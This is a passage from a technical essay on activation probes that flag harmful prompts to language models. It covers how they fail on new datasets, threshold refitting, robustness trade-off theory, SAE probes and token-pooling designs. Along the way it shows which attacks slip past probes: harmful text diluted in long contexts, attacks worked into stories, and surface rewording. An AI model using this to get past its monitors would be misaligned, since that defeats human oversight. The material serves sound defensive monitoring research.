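| Harmless, new form | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4% |

The imaginary probe misses harmful prompts that lack the cue and flags harmless prompts that have it. No threshold fixes both errors, because the harmful prompt in a new form scores 1 and the harmless prompt in the familiar form scores 3. The real probe does respond somewhat to content. Removing the harm from AdvBench prompts lowered its flag rate by about 20 points, but changing their wording lowered it by another 75.

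In the out-of-distribution test, which is the nearest substitute for the missing figure, the probe may have learned a very simple cue. BeaverTails and ForbiddenQuestions contain questions, while Alpaca contains mostly commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe could separate them by treating questions as harmful. It would then let through the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, which are largely commands, and flag some of the many harmless questions in Dolly. The results in the first table fit this explanation, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. A builder could test it by rewriting HarmBench's commands as questions and counting how many more the probe flags.

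### Is the threshold misplaced?

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn surface patterns rather than harmfulness, and that this is inherent to probing. Their tests support the first claim for the probes they trained, but don't establish the second, which is much stronger. These probes had a fixed threshold and very narrow training data, and either could make a probe fail even if the model's activations contain all the information needed to detect harmfulness.

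A misplaced threshold is the easiest of these problems to fix. Prompts from a new source may all score lower than the training prompts did, while harmful ones still score above harmless ones. Recall would then drop sharply at the old threshold, but lowering the threshold would restore it. If the probe has instead learned the wrong cue, harmful prompts no longer score above harmless ones, and moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms.

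Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so their results give only indirect evidence, through the Dolly column, about which of the two cases applies. Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench attacks. That could not happen if HarmBench attacks generally scored above Dolly prompts, so changing the threshold would not fully fix those nine probes. The other five ranked the attacks somewhat higher, and a lower threshold would catch more of them. It would also flag more harmless prompts, though, and four of the five already flagged at least 12% of Dolly.

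A direct test is to freeze the probe's weights and refit only the threshold, using a few labelled examples from the new source. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) did this with probes that detect whether a model has watched enough of a video to answer a question. On seven test sets where the share of positive cases differed from training, accuracy with the original threshold averaged 23 points below what the best threshold would have given. Refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap.

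Accuracy is a misleading measure of how well refitting the threshold repairs the probe, because most of the videos in those sets were "not ready". Even the best threshold beat a rule that always answers "not ready" by at most 2.8 points. A builder should therefore refit the threshold to a fixed false positive rate (FPR) and measure recall, or compute AUC on the new source. If AUC is high and recall at the old threshold is low, the threshold is the problem. If AUC is low too, the probe needs different training data or a different design.

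When probes for malicious prompts do worse on new datasets, most of the loss comes from poorer ranking of malicious prompts above benign ones, rather than from a badly placed threshold. David and colleagues refitted the threshold for each left-out dataset, and recall still fell steeply. Fomin kept the same thresholds throughout and found that a looser one raised detection of harmful requests only from 65% to 70%, while nearly doubling false alarms from 3.7% to 6.8%.

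### Is the training data too narrow?

Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out probes allow a rough estimate of what narrow data costs. They read the last layer of the same Llama-3.1-8B model that Wang and colleagues used, but each trained on 16 datasets instead of two:

| Left-out dataset | Probes trained on two datasets | Probes trained on 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, caught | 15% to 42% | 91% |
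| HarmBench, caught | 8% to 29% | 43% |
| Dolly, wrongly flagged | 6% to 14% | 0.4% |

The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different classifiers and prompt formats. Still, broader training data coincided with both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, which changing the threshold cannot achieve. But much of the gain in recall seems to come from having similar requests in the training data. When neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in its training data, Fomin's probe did little better on them than the best narrowly trained probe.

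Wang and colleagues also varied the classifier and the model while keeping the data the same. On Gemma-3-4B, they replaced the support vector machine with a logistic regression and with a small neural network. All three classifiers reached 99.0% on familiar prompts and between 23% and 30% on cleaned ones. The neural network did somewhat better on the paraphrases, with 90% against 83%. Models without any safety training gave much the same results as their chat versions, and in two of the three pairs, the probe on the version without safety training caught slightly more of the AdvBench prompts. These results are expected if the data is the cause, because when form and harm always occur together in training, even a better classifier can't tell which of them the label refers to.

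### Is the information there at all?

A probe can detect harmfulness only if the activations it reads contain information about it. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each request was malicious. The models answered correctly for at least 96% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost all of those in Alpaca and Dolly, so they can distinguish malicious requests from benign ones when prompted to.

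This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers did not test the models on the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so the models may have relied on some of the same surface cues as the probes. And even if a model classifies a request as harmful or harmless when prompted to, it may not do so when processing the request normally, which is when the probe reads its activations.

Sim and Park (2026) provide better evidence in *Geometry-Lite*. They trained probes on six safety benchmarks at a time and tested them on a seventh, using nine models. When XSTest was the held-out benchmark, single-layer probes ranked its prompts with an average AUC of 0.975. Alarming words appear in both the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, so the probes must have used something else in the models' ordinary activations. This is evidence against the idea that probes can only learn surface patterns. Wang and colleagues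 found false alarms on XSTest, but their probes were trained on far less varied data and used a fixed threshold, so the two results are compatible.

### Would another layer, or several, do better?

The last layer might be a bad layer to probe, since it is used to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the AdvBench test at the first and middle layers of three models. Recall was 23% to 33% at the first layer, 32% to 46% at the middle layer and 34% to 43% at the last.

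First-layer probes already reached between 94% and 98% accuracy on familiar prompts, although after one layer the model has done little more than look up each token and mix in some information from earlier ones. If a probe does this well before the model has processed much of a prompt's meaning, the dataset is probably too easy. Training a first-layer probe is a quick way to check for this.

Fomin's results suggest that the best layer and token position for a probe depend on the attack. Recall on HarmBench stayed between 43% and 46% at all five layers tested. It rose to 65% when the probe read a slightly later token, just before the model's reply, but the same change cut recall on a set of email injections from 71% to 29%. On another set of injections, accuracy was 7% at layer 19 and 63% at the last layer. Choosing one layer and one token position by average score therefore also affects which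 attacks the probe misses.

Reading several layers avoids part of that choice. Sim and Park fitted a linear probe at every layer, then trained a second logistic regression to combine the scores. They also tried a simpler version that doesn't optimise a boundary at each layer. Like the nearest-average method that Fomin tried, it relies on the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, but it scores a new prompt by its position along the line between them. The AUCs below are averages over the nine models:

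| Probe | Familiar benchmarks | Left-out benchmarks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, fitted boundary | 0.941 | 0.842 | 0.099 |
| All layers, fitted boundaries | 0.954 | 0.889 | 0.065 |
| All layers, class averages | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.022 |

Using every layer helped a little on familiar benchmarks and considerably more on unfamiliar ones, though not on all of them. With ToxicChat left out, AUC rose from 0.751 for the single layer to 0.877 for the class averages, but with BeaverTails left out, it fell from 0.754 to 0.733.

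A probe that reads more layers also has more weights to fit. Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one token at one layer with Cunningham and colleagues' design, which reads every layer at every token. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the smaller probe has 3,584 weights and the larger one has 100,352. The smaller probe needed fewer labels to approach its best performance, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful.

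The fitted boundaries clearly beat the class averages on familiar benchmarks, but not on unfamiliar ones. Sim and Park traced this to how far apart the harmful and harmless scores lie at each layer. The fitted boundaries separated the scores about 2.6 times as widely as the class averages did on the training benchmarks, but slightly less widely on the three hardest left-out benchmarks. Neither method was good enough on those three to serve as the only monitor. At 5% FPR, probes built from distances to the class averages caught 38% of unsafe prompts, and probes built from fitted boundaries caught 34%.

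## Whether a closer fit to typical inputs must cost robustness

Sim and Park's results suggest that fitting typical inputs closely makes a probe less robust. Whether every builder faces this trade-off depends on what "trade-off" means, and people use the word for three different things.

An operator can lower the threshold of any probe, good or bad, to catch more attacks in exchange for more false alarms. If a new kind of attack scores two standard deviations below familiar ones, the probe from the million-conversation example catches 24% of the new attacks at an FPR of 0.1%. At an FPR of 1%, it catches 52%, but false alarms rise from about 1,000 to about 10,000.

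An engineer can also choose between two probes with the same FPR. In the pair imagined earlier, the second probe's recall is 7 points lower on familiar attacks (88% against 95%) and 30 points higher on unfamiliar ones (70% against 40%). This tradeoff is specific to those two probes. A third probe with the same FPR that caught 96% of familiar attacks and 75% of unfamiliar ones would be better than either of them on both kinds of attack.

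The strongest claim is that for some data, no possible probe can do well on both typical inputs and novel or adversarial ones. Establishing this requires a proof, because experiments can only compare existing probes. A proof covers only data that meet its assumptions.

### A case where the conflict is unavoidable

The best-known proof of a trade-off comes from research on image classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses simple artificial data with two labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong cue, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak cues, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred slightly to the label's side of zero.

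Suppose there are 10,000 weak cues, each with a mean of 0.02 in the label's direction. A single weak cue has the right sign 50.8% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.02 but divides the noise by 100, to a standard deviation of 0.01. The average therefore has the right sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong cue.

Now an adversary shifts every weak cue by 0.04 against the label. Each shift is much smaller than the cue's standard deviation, but the average moves from 0.02 to −0.02 and is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong cue is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign.

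| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak cues only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best possible combination for ordinary inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% |

Training for accuracy pushes a classifier towards the bottom row. The most accurate way to combine the cues is to add up the evidence from all of them, measured in log odds. The strong cue contributes ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A weak cue contributes only 0.0008 on average, but 10,000 of them contribute 8. On ordinary data the weak cues together are therefore better evidence than the strong cue, and the training objective doesn't penalize relying on cues that an adversary can change.

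Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier that errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can therefore be right on at most 19% of inputs under attack.

The strong cue is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, so a classifier that does better must sometimes overrule it, which it can do only when the weak cues disagree with it. The attack makes the weak cues disagree with the strong cue on nearly all the inputs where the strong cue is right. These inputs then look just like the ordinary inputs where the strong cue is wrong, and they are 19 times as common (95% versus 5%). More training data doesn't help, since the classifier already has the best possible weights.

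Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with weak cues twice as strong as these, an ordinary support vector machine is over 99% accurate on normal inputs and under 1% accurate under attack. Training it on attacked inputs instead gives 95% accuracy on both. They saw a similar pattern in real images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier restricted to the features that correlate well with the label was fairly robust, and adding weaker features made it more accurate on normal inputs but less robust.

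A linear probe also combines thousands of numbers, many of which may be only weakly related to harm. But an attacker who types text has far less control than the adversary in the proof, because they can't shift each number in an activation at will by choosing words, especially when the words still have to convey the request.

### When the classes are well separated

The conflict arises only because the strong cue is wrong 5% of the time. If it were always right, a classifier that used only this cue would be perfect on both ordinary and attacked inputs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image data are closer to this case.

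They suppose that any two inputs with different labels lie at least 2*r* apart, and they assign each input to the class with the nearest possible member. If an adversary moves an input by less than *r*, the input stays within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data. The data that Tsipras and colleagues invented aren't separated this way, because the strong cue is sometimes wrong and the bell curves of the weak cues overlap.

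Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between differently labeled images in four datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 at the pixel where they differ most. Standard experiments let an adversary change each pixel by up to 0.031. The distances in the other datasets were also well above the allowed change, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

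Finding the classifier is harder than proving it exists, because the proof constructs it from every possible member of each class and training supplies only some of them. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained still showed a conflict between accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on normal images and 0% under attack, while one of the robust training methods gave 84.5% and 48.6%. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the robust method's figures to 84.7% and 52.3%. At least part of the conflict therefore came from the training methods rather than the data.

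*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) contains a different objection to the weak-cue example. If an input's strong cue is already wrong and an adversary shifts its weak cues, all the evidence points to the other class, so the input no longer counts as an adversarial example under the paper's definition. This objection is weaker for a safety monitor. A request is harmful because of the help it would give, so it remains harmful even if everything the probe can measure makes it look innocent.

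Harmful and harmless prompts are often not well separated as text, but their activations may still lie far apart, as the high AUCs that Sim and Park found on XSTest suggest. Fitting typical inputs more closely is most likely to reduce robustness when a request's content doesn't settle whether it is harmful. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same question, and then no probe can tell them apart. If their questions differ slightly in tone or phrasing, a probe can gain accuracy on typical inputs by using those weak cues, but a poisoner can easily imitate them.

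### Shifts that nobody designed

Most unfamiliar inputs are not attacks, and there is evidence that accuracy on these inputs can improve together with accuracy on typical ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and tested them on familiar data and on new data for the same task. When plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two accuracies lay close to a rising straight line. For CIFAR-10 and a later dataset built to imitate it, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. Older methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as modern networks, and longer training or more data moved models along the line rather than off it.

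Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern, so an engineer can't assume that the probe that does best on familiar data will also do best on new data. For example, on Camelyon17, where the task is to spot tumours in tissue scans, models with 95% accuracy on scans from familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined that exception more closely. They took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each many times, so their classifiers were effectively probes. They varied the random seed and the length of training, and trained some classifiers with a method that makes each rely on different features.

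Among classifiers built on the same network, higher accuracy at familiar hospitals often went with lower accuracy at the new one. In some cases both rose at first, then accuracy at the new hospital fell while accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising. The pattern vanished when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only classifiers trained for the same length of time. They think earlier studies missed it because of similar choices about which classifiers to compare. They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

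They supported this with a theorem about linear models. In their model, reliable features relate to the label in the same way in all data, while shortcuts relate to it differently in new data. Adding a shortcut lowers the error on familiar data because, as in the weak-cue example, the reliable features leave some error. If the shortcut's relation to the label changes enough, adding it raises the error on new data.

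Teney and colleagues suggest that whether accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data depends on the size of the shift. After a small shift, most cues still work, and the two accuracies rise together. After a larger one, some cues become misleading, and the accuracies may be unrelated or move in opposite directions. After an extreme shift, little learned from the old data is useful. Fomin's probes for malicious prompts look like the middle case, since they all did almost perfectly on familiar data but their performance fell by very different amounts on datasets left out of training.

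Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the label, can reverse the usual positive correlation between accuracy on typical inputs and accuracy on new ones. They also proved a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on new data under these conditions. This is a concern for probes because an activation has thousands of numbers, and a probe can use irrelevant ones to fit a few wrong labels. That may do little damage until new inputs differ in those numbers.

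The conflict may not be permanent. Teney and colleagues point out that all of their classifiers do worse, at both familiar and new hospitals, than the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge of the task. Adding more data of the same kind is less promising because it carries the same bias.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of a trade-off that a better method removed. It compares two ways of adapting a pretrained image model to a new task: fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network, and linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Averaged over ten tests, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data (59% against 66%).

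They traced the loss to changes in the network's features while the last layer's weights, which start out random, are still settling. Fine-tuning alters the features only in directions in which the training examples vary, and the last layer comes to match the altered features. Inputs unlike the training examples still produce features close to the old ones, which the new last layer handles badly.

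Training the last layer first and fine-tuning afterwards limits the distortion of pretrained features, because they then need to change very little. This beat plain fine-tuning by one point on familiar data and ten on unfamiliar data, and it beat linear probing on both. One advantage of an activation probe over a fine-tuned monitor is that it leaves the model fixed and so avoids this distortion. However, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning could beat linear probing on unfamiliar data too when the pretrained features were weaker or the shift was small.

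### Probes built from readable features

If probes go wrong because they fit thousands of numbers too freely, limiting them to a few meaningful ones might help. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem well suited to this because they rewrite an activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero. A probe that uses only a feature for "violence" and another for "weapons" should be less able to rely on punctuation or formatting.

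Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. For each task they chose the SAE features whose averages differed most between the two labels, then fitted a logistic regression on those features. They then picked the method with the best validation score for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. When SAE probes were included, they were picked for 14 tasks, and average performance on ordinary test data fell slightly.

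Eight further tests used shifted data, such as translated text or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on these tests. A post about this research, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how the team was repeatedly misled by promising SAE results that disappeared once they found a strong ordinary method to compare against.

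In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task much closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes to detect harmful intent, using harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from Alpaca. They disguised some requests with jailbreaks and made some alarming text harmless, for instance by asking only for its word count. To test the probes on unfamiliar inputs, they used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless uses of alarming text.

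An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar inputs. SAE probes with around 20 features could match it on familiar inputs but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. In another test, the researchers reconstructed each activation from the SAE's features and trained an ordinary probe on the result. This lowered AUC by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture therefore mattered little for typical inputs and much more for new ones, which is the opposite of what was hoped.

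The figure of 0.999 needs some care, since it is far above what probes achieve when whole datasets are missing from training. The shift was fairly mild, because the unfamiliar set drew on AdvBench, whose requests resemble those in HarmBench. Smith and colleagues had also cleaned the training data first, and SAE features had helped them do it. One of the features that best separated the two sources responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the cleaning, the ordinary probe might have treated a question mark as a sign of innocence. (Wang and colleagues' probes may have learned the same cue in reverse.)

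Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that these experiments don't really test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier that depends on few concepts doesn't necessarily generalise better. Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person read the features and remove those that look irrelevant, which an ordinary probe doesn't allow. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it still counts against SAEs if SAE probes fail where ordinary probes succeed.

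Kantamneni and colleagues had already run a small version of the test that Marks describes, with a language model as the judge. Their SAE probe for detecting the phrase "living room" in English text did badly on the shifted version of the task. One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, and another to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, but a third task seemed to need all eight. Removing suspicious features seems to help modestly at best, as it did when Fomin tried it.

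SAE probes did better in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), which built probes for harassment and violence from the activations of a version of GPT-4o. The probes used each SAE feature's highest value anywhere in the passage, which helped them detect a brief offence in a long text. They generally beat ordinary probes on familiar data.

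To see how well the advantage carried over, Tillman and Mossing trained each kind of probe on different numbers of examples, then took probes with equal AUC on familiar data and compared their AUC on unfamiliar data. This is a good way to separate robustness from general quality. The unfamiliar data differed in language or in whether the passage was a conversation. In two of four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than ordinary probes that did equally well on the familiar data.

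Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, a deeper problem that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also raises. A feature labelled "violence" may respond to something narrower or stranger than its label suggests. Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results. By December 2025, their team was testing its methods on concrete tasks instead of trying to understand whole models, as Nanda describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

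### Features chosen for their causal role

A feature can be easy to read without affecting what the model does. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) selected features by their effect in order to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. Correctness is a different target from harm, but predicting it raises the same problem of unfamiliar inputs.

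One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. To answer, the model has to work out whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one. The method, which they call counterfactual simulation, goes like this:

1. Find the part of the activation that holds such an intermediate result. The test is to copy that part from one question's run into another's and check that the answer changes as the copied result implies.
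2. For a new question, copy the same part of its activation into the runs of several questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Check whether those runs now produce the answer that the copied result implies. If they do so consistently, the model has probably worked out the new question in its usual way, so predict that its answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt, and with an ordinary probe placed where the causal features are. Two of their ten shifts show the range of outcomes. (In the second task, the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to.)

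| Method | Price task, AUC when familiar | With another currency format | Names task, AUC when familiar | In another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Probe on the causal features | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

On the price task, an engineer who chose by AUC on familiar questions would reject counterfactual simulation and end up with a much worse detector once the currency changed. On the names task, counterfactual simulation was better both on familiar questions and after the shift. Moving the ordinary probe to the causal features never lowered performance in these examples, either on familiar questions or after the shift, and on the price task it improved performance after the shift.

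Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten shifts. Its advantage was smallest where the researchers knew least about how the model solves the task. On familiar multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the model's own confidence was a slightly better predictor.

"Harmful request" covers so many things that there may be no single mechanism to find, which is a serious obstacle for safety monitoring. A builder could instead look for the features that cause the model to refuse, but a monitor built on those would tend to miss the harmful requests that the model answers. The method also requires several extra runs of the model for every check, and this added compute removes much of the reason for using a probe.

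### Probes that do better on both counts

Some changes that need fewer resources improve probes on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Sim and Park's probes improved on both when they read every layer instead of one. Tillman and Mossing got a similar result by adding a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and reading the activation at the end of the question. These probes did better than ordinary ones on familiar data, especially with few training examples. When both kinds of probe had the same AUC on familiar data, the probes with the added question matched or beat the ordinary ones on new data in all four comparisons. But adding the question requires the model to process the passage again.

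An engineer can test whether a choice is necessary by comparing the detection rates of all candidate probes at the same false positive rate, on both familiar attacks and attacks from held-out sources. Any probe that another beats on both measures can be discarded. If only one probe remains, it is the best candidate on both measures and no compromise is needed. If several remain, the engineer has to choose between detecting more familiar attacks and detecting more from held-out sources, at least until someone builds a better probe.

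The candidates should include probes that score slightly lower on familiar data, such as those with stronger limits on their weights or a shorter training run. Teney and colleagues criticise studies that discard every model below the top score on familiar data and then report no conflict between familiar accuracy and robustness, because the discarded models could have revealed one. The final test should also use data sources that played no part in choosing the probe. Otherwise, the chosen probe may simply be the one that best suits the left-out datasets used to select it.

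## Choosing the probe's architecture, training data and prompt

An engineer building candidate probes first has to decide how each one will pool its readings of a prompt's tokens into one score. Kramár and colleagues tested many ways of pooling because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a probe trained on short prompts can easily miss an attack in one that long.

### Five ways to pool tokens

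Let vⱼ be the value that a probe assigns to token j, with high values indicating harm. A linear probe computes it as a weighted sum of the token's activation. In the more elaborate probes, a small neural network transforms the activation before the weighted sum. Some probes also compute an attention score aⱼ from separate learned weights, which determines how much the token counts. The main pooling rules for a prompt of n tokens are:

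| Pooling rule | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Mean | (v₁ + … + vₙ) / n |
| Moving average | The largest mⱼ, where mⱼ = 0.5·vⱼ + 0.5·mⱼ₋₁ and m₀ = 0 |
| Attention | Σ exp(aⱼ)·vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ), summed over all tokens |
| MultiMax | The largest vⱼ |
| Rolling means with attention | The attention formula applied to every run of 10 neighbouring tokens, then the largest result |

(The last three rules usually have several "heads", each with its own learned weights, and the probe adds up their results. One head is enough to show how they work.)

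A made-up example shows how these rules differ. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens, each with a value of 2, while harmless tokens have a value of −1. The probe flags any score above 0. If it uses attention, each attack token has a weight exp(a) of 100 and every other token has a weight of 1. The short prompt below contains the attack and 20 harmless tokens, and the long one contains the attack and 9,980 harmless tokens. The last column shows a harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens with one alarming word, such as "exploit" in a code comment, which has a value of 4.

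| Pooling rule | Short prompt with attack | Long prompt with attack | Long harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Moving average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Attention | 1.97 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| MultiMax | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rolling means with attention | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

A probe that averages over tokens misses the attack once 40 or more harmless tokens surround it. An attention probe that gives attack tokens 100 times the weight of harmless ones raises that limit to 4,000, but the harmless long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' tests averaged over 900,000 tokens. To catch the same attack at that length, the probe would have to weight attack tokens about 22,500 times as heavily. Training on short prompts does little to push the ratio that high, because a ratio of 100 already brings the score to 1.97 out of a possible 2.

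Taking a maximum avoids this dilution, but a single token scored too high can then cause a false alarm, and this is more likely in longer prompts because they contain more tokens. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, MultiMax would flag 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens.

Rolling means are a compromise, because a high score normally requires several neighbouring tokens to look harmful. The stray word could still produce a high score if the probe also gave it a large attention weight. With a weight of 100, it would dominate its window, and the harmless prompt would score 3.6.

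All of these rules take little compute to run. Kramár and colleagues show that even an attention probe can update its score after each token using two stored numbers per head, without a new pass over the whole text.

### Hard negatives and the weighted error

A probe for cyberattack requests has to distinguish them from legitimate security work, which uses the same vocabulary. Kramár and colleagues therefore collected hard negatives, harmless examples that closely resemble attacks. Some are short prompts, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in Apache Struts or a request to check code for vulnerabilities. Others are conversations about security that seem to be building towards an attack but never become malicious.

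The other harmless test sets contain ordinary traffic, with both short and very long coding prompts. The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding a coding request with entire code repositories on related subjects. They made long attacks in a similar way, placing the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The remaining attacks are short requests, conversations that gradually turn malicious, short requests altered with known jailbreaks, and "red-team" prompts, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro worked an attack into a story.

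A probe with one threshold has a different error rate on each of these nine sets. To combine them, the researchers used a weighted average:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights.

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as 10 points of missed attacks or 25 points of false alarms on hard negatives. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are rare, and because they can accept occasionally flagging a security question but almost never an unrelated one.

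The weights apply to rates, not to numbers of requests. Suppose there is just one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks, and that one real request in 10,000 is an attack. One missed attack then counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, so misses count for more than you would expect from "50 to 5".

The researchers used the same formula to set each probe's threshold. They chose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on validation data (examples kept apart from training and final testing) and then left it fixed.

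### What the error table shows

These are the results for nine probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers simply asked to classify each prompt. The first three columns of figures are false alarms and the last three are misses, so lower is better throughout:

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Hard-negative conversations flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
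|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Trained with attention, read with MultiMax | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
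| MultiMax in training and use | 0.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Trained with rolling means, read with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.9% | 11.5% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 23.0% |
| Found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

On short prompts, which most resemble the training data, the probes are hard to tell apart. They flag between 0.1% and 1.9% of ordinary prompts and miss between 8% and 15% of attacks. On long prompts, the share of missed attacks ranges from 0% to 99%. An engineer who tested only on short prompts could easily choose the attention probe, which flags just 0.3% of ordinary prompts and misses 10% of short attacks. It flags none of the 812 harmless long prompts either, but it misses 87.9% of long attacks.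 (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", but their figures show the opposite problem.)

An attention-trained probe read with MultiMax makes the opposite errors. It catches every long attack and all but 3.9% of the red-team attacks, but it also flags 44% of harmless long prompts. Its flag on a long prompt is weak evidence because it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 2.3, compared with about 79 for the selected probe. The MultiMax probe also flags 70.5% of hard-negative conversations, so it may catch red-team stories largely because it flags most text about security. Harmless stories about hacking would be a good test of this, but the study has none.

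The selected probe, which uses rolling means, almost completely solves the problem of length, flagging 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missing 3.0% of long attacks. But it misses 42.5% of red-team attacks, about as many as the attention probe (43.4%). Averaging over windows helps the probe detect an attack surrounded by harmless text, but not one whose own tokens no longer look like an attack.

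Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. The percentages for hard-negative conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set evidently held 61 conversations, and one conversation changes the result by 1.6 points. Applying the weights to the printed error rates gives different totals from the weighted errors Kramár and colleagues report, although the same group of monitors performs best.

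### How other weights change the result

The researchers had first given missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. They abandoned this because the probes missed too many attacks, but they published the results. Lowering the weight on misses raises the thresholds, and it can also change which training run they keep for each probe:

| Probe | Weight on misses | Harmless long prompts flagged | Hard-negative conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
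|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.2% | 47.6% |
| Trained with attention, read with MultiMax | 5 | 44.0% | 70.5% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Trained with attention, read with MultiMax | 1 | 3.8% | 24.6% | 2.2% | 41.5% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 5 | 1.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
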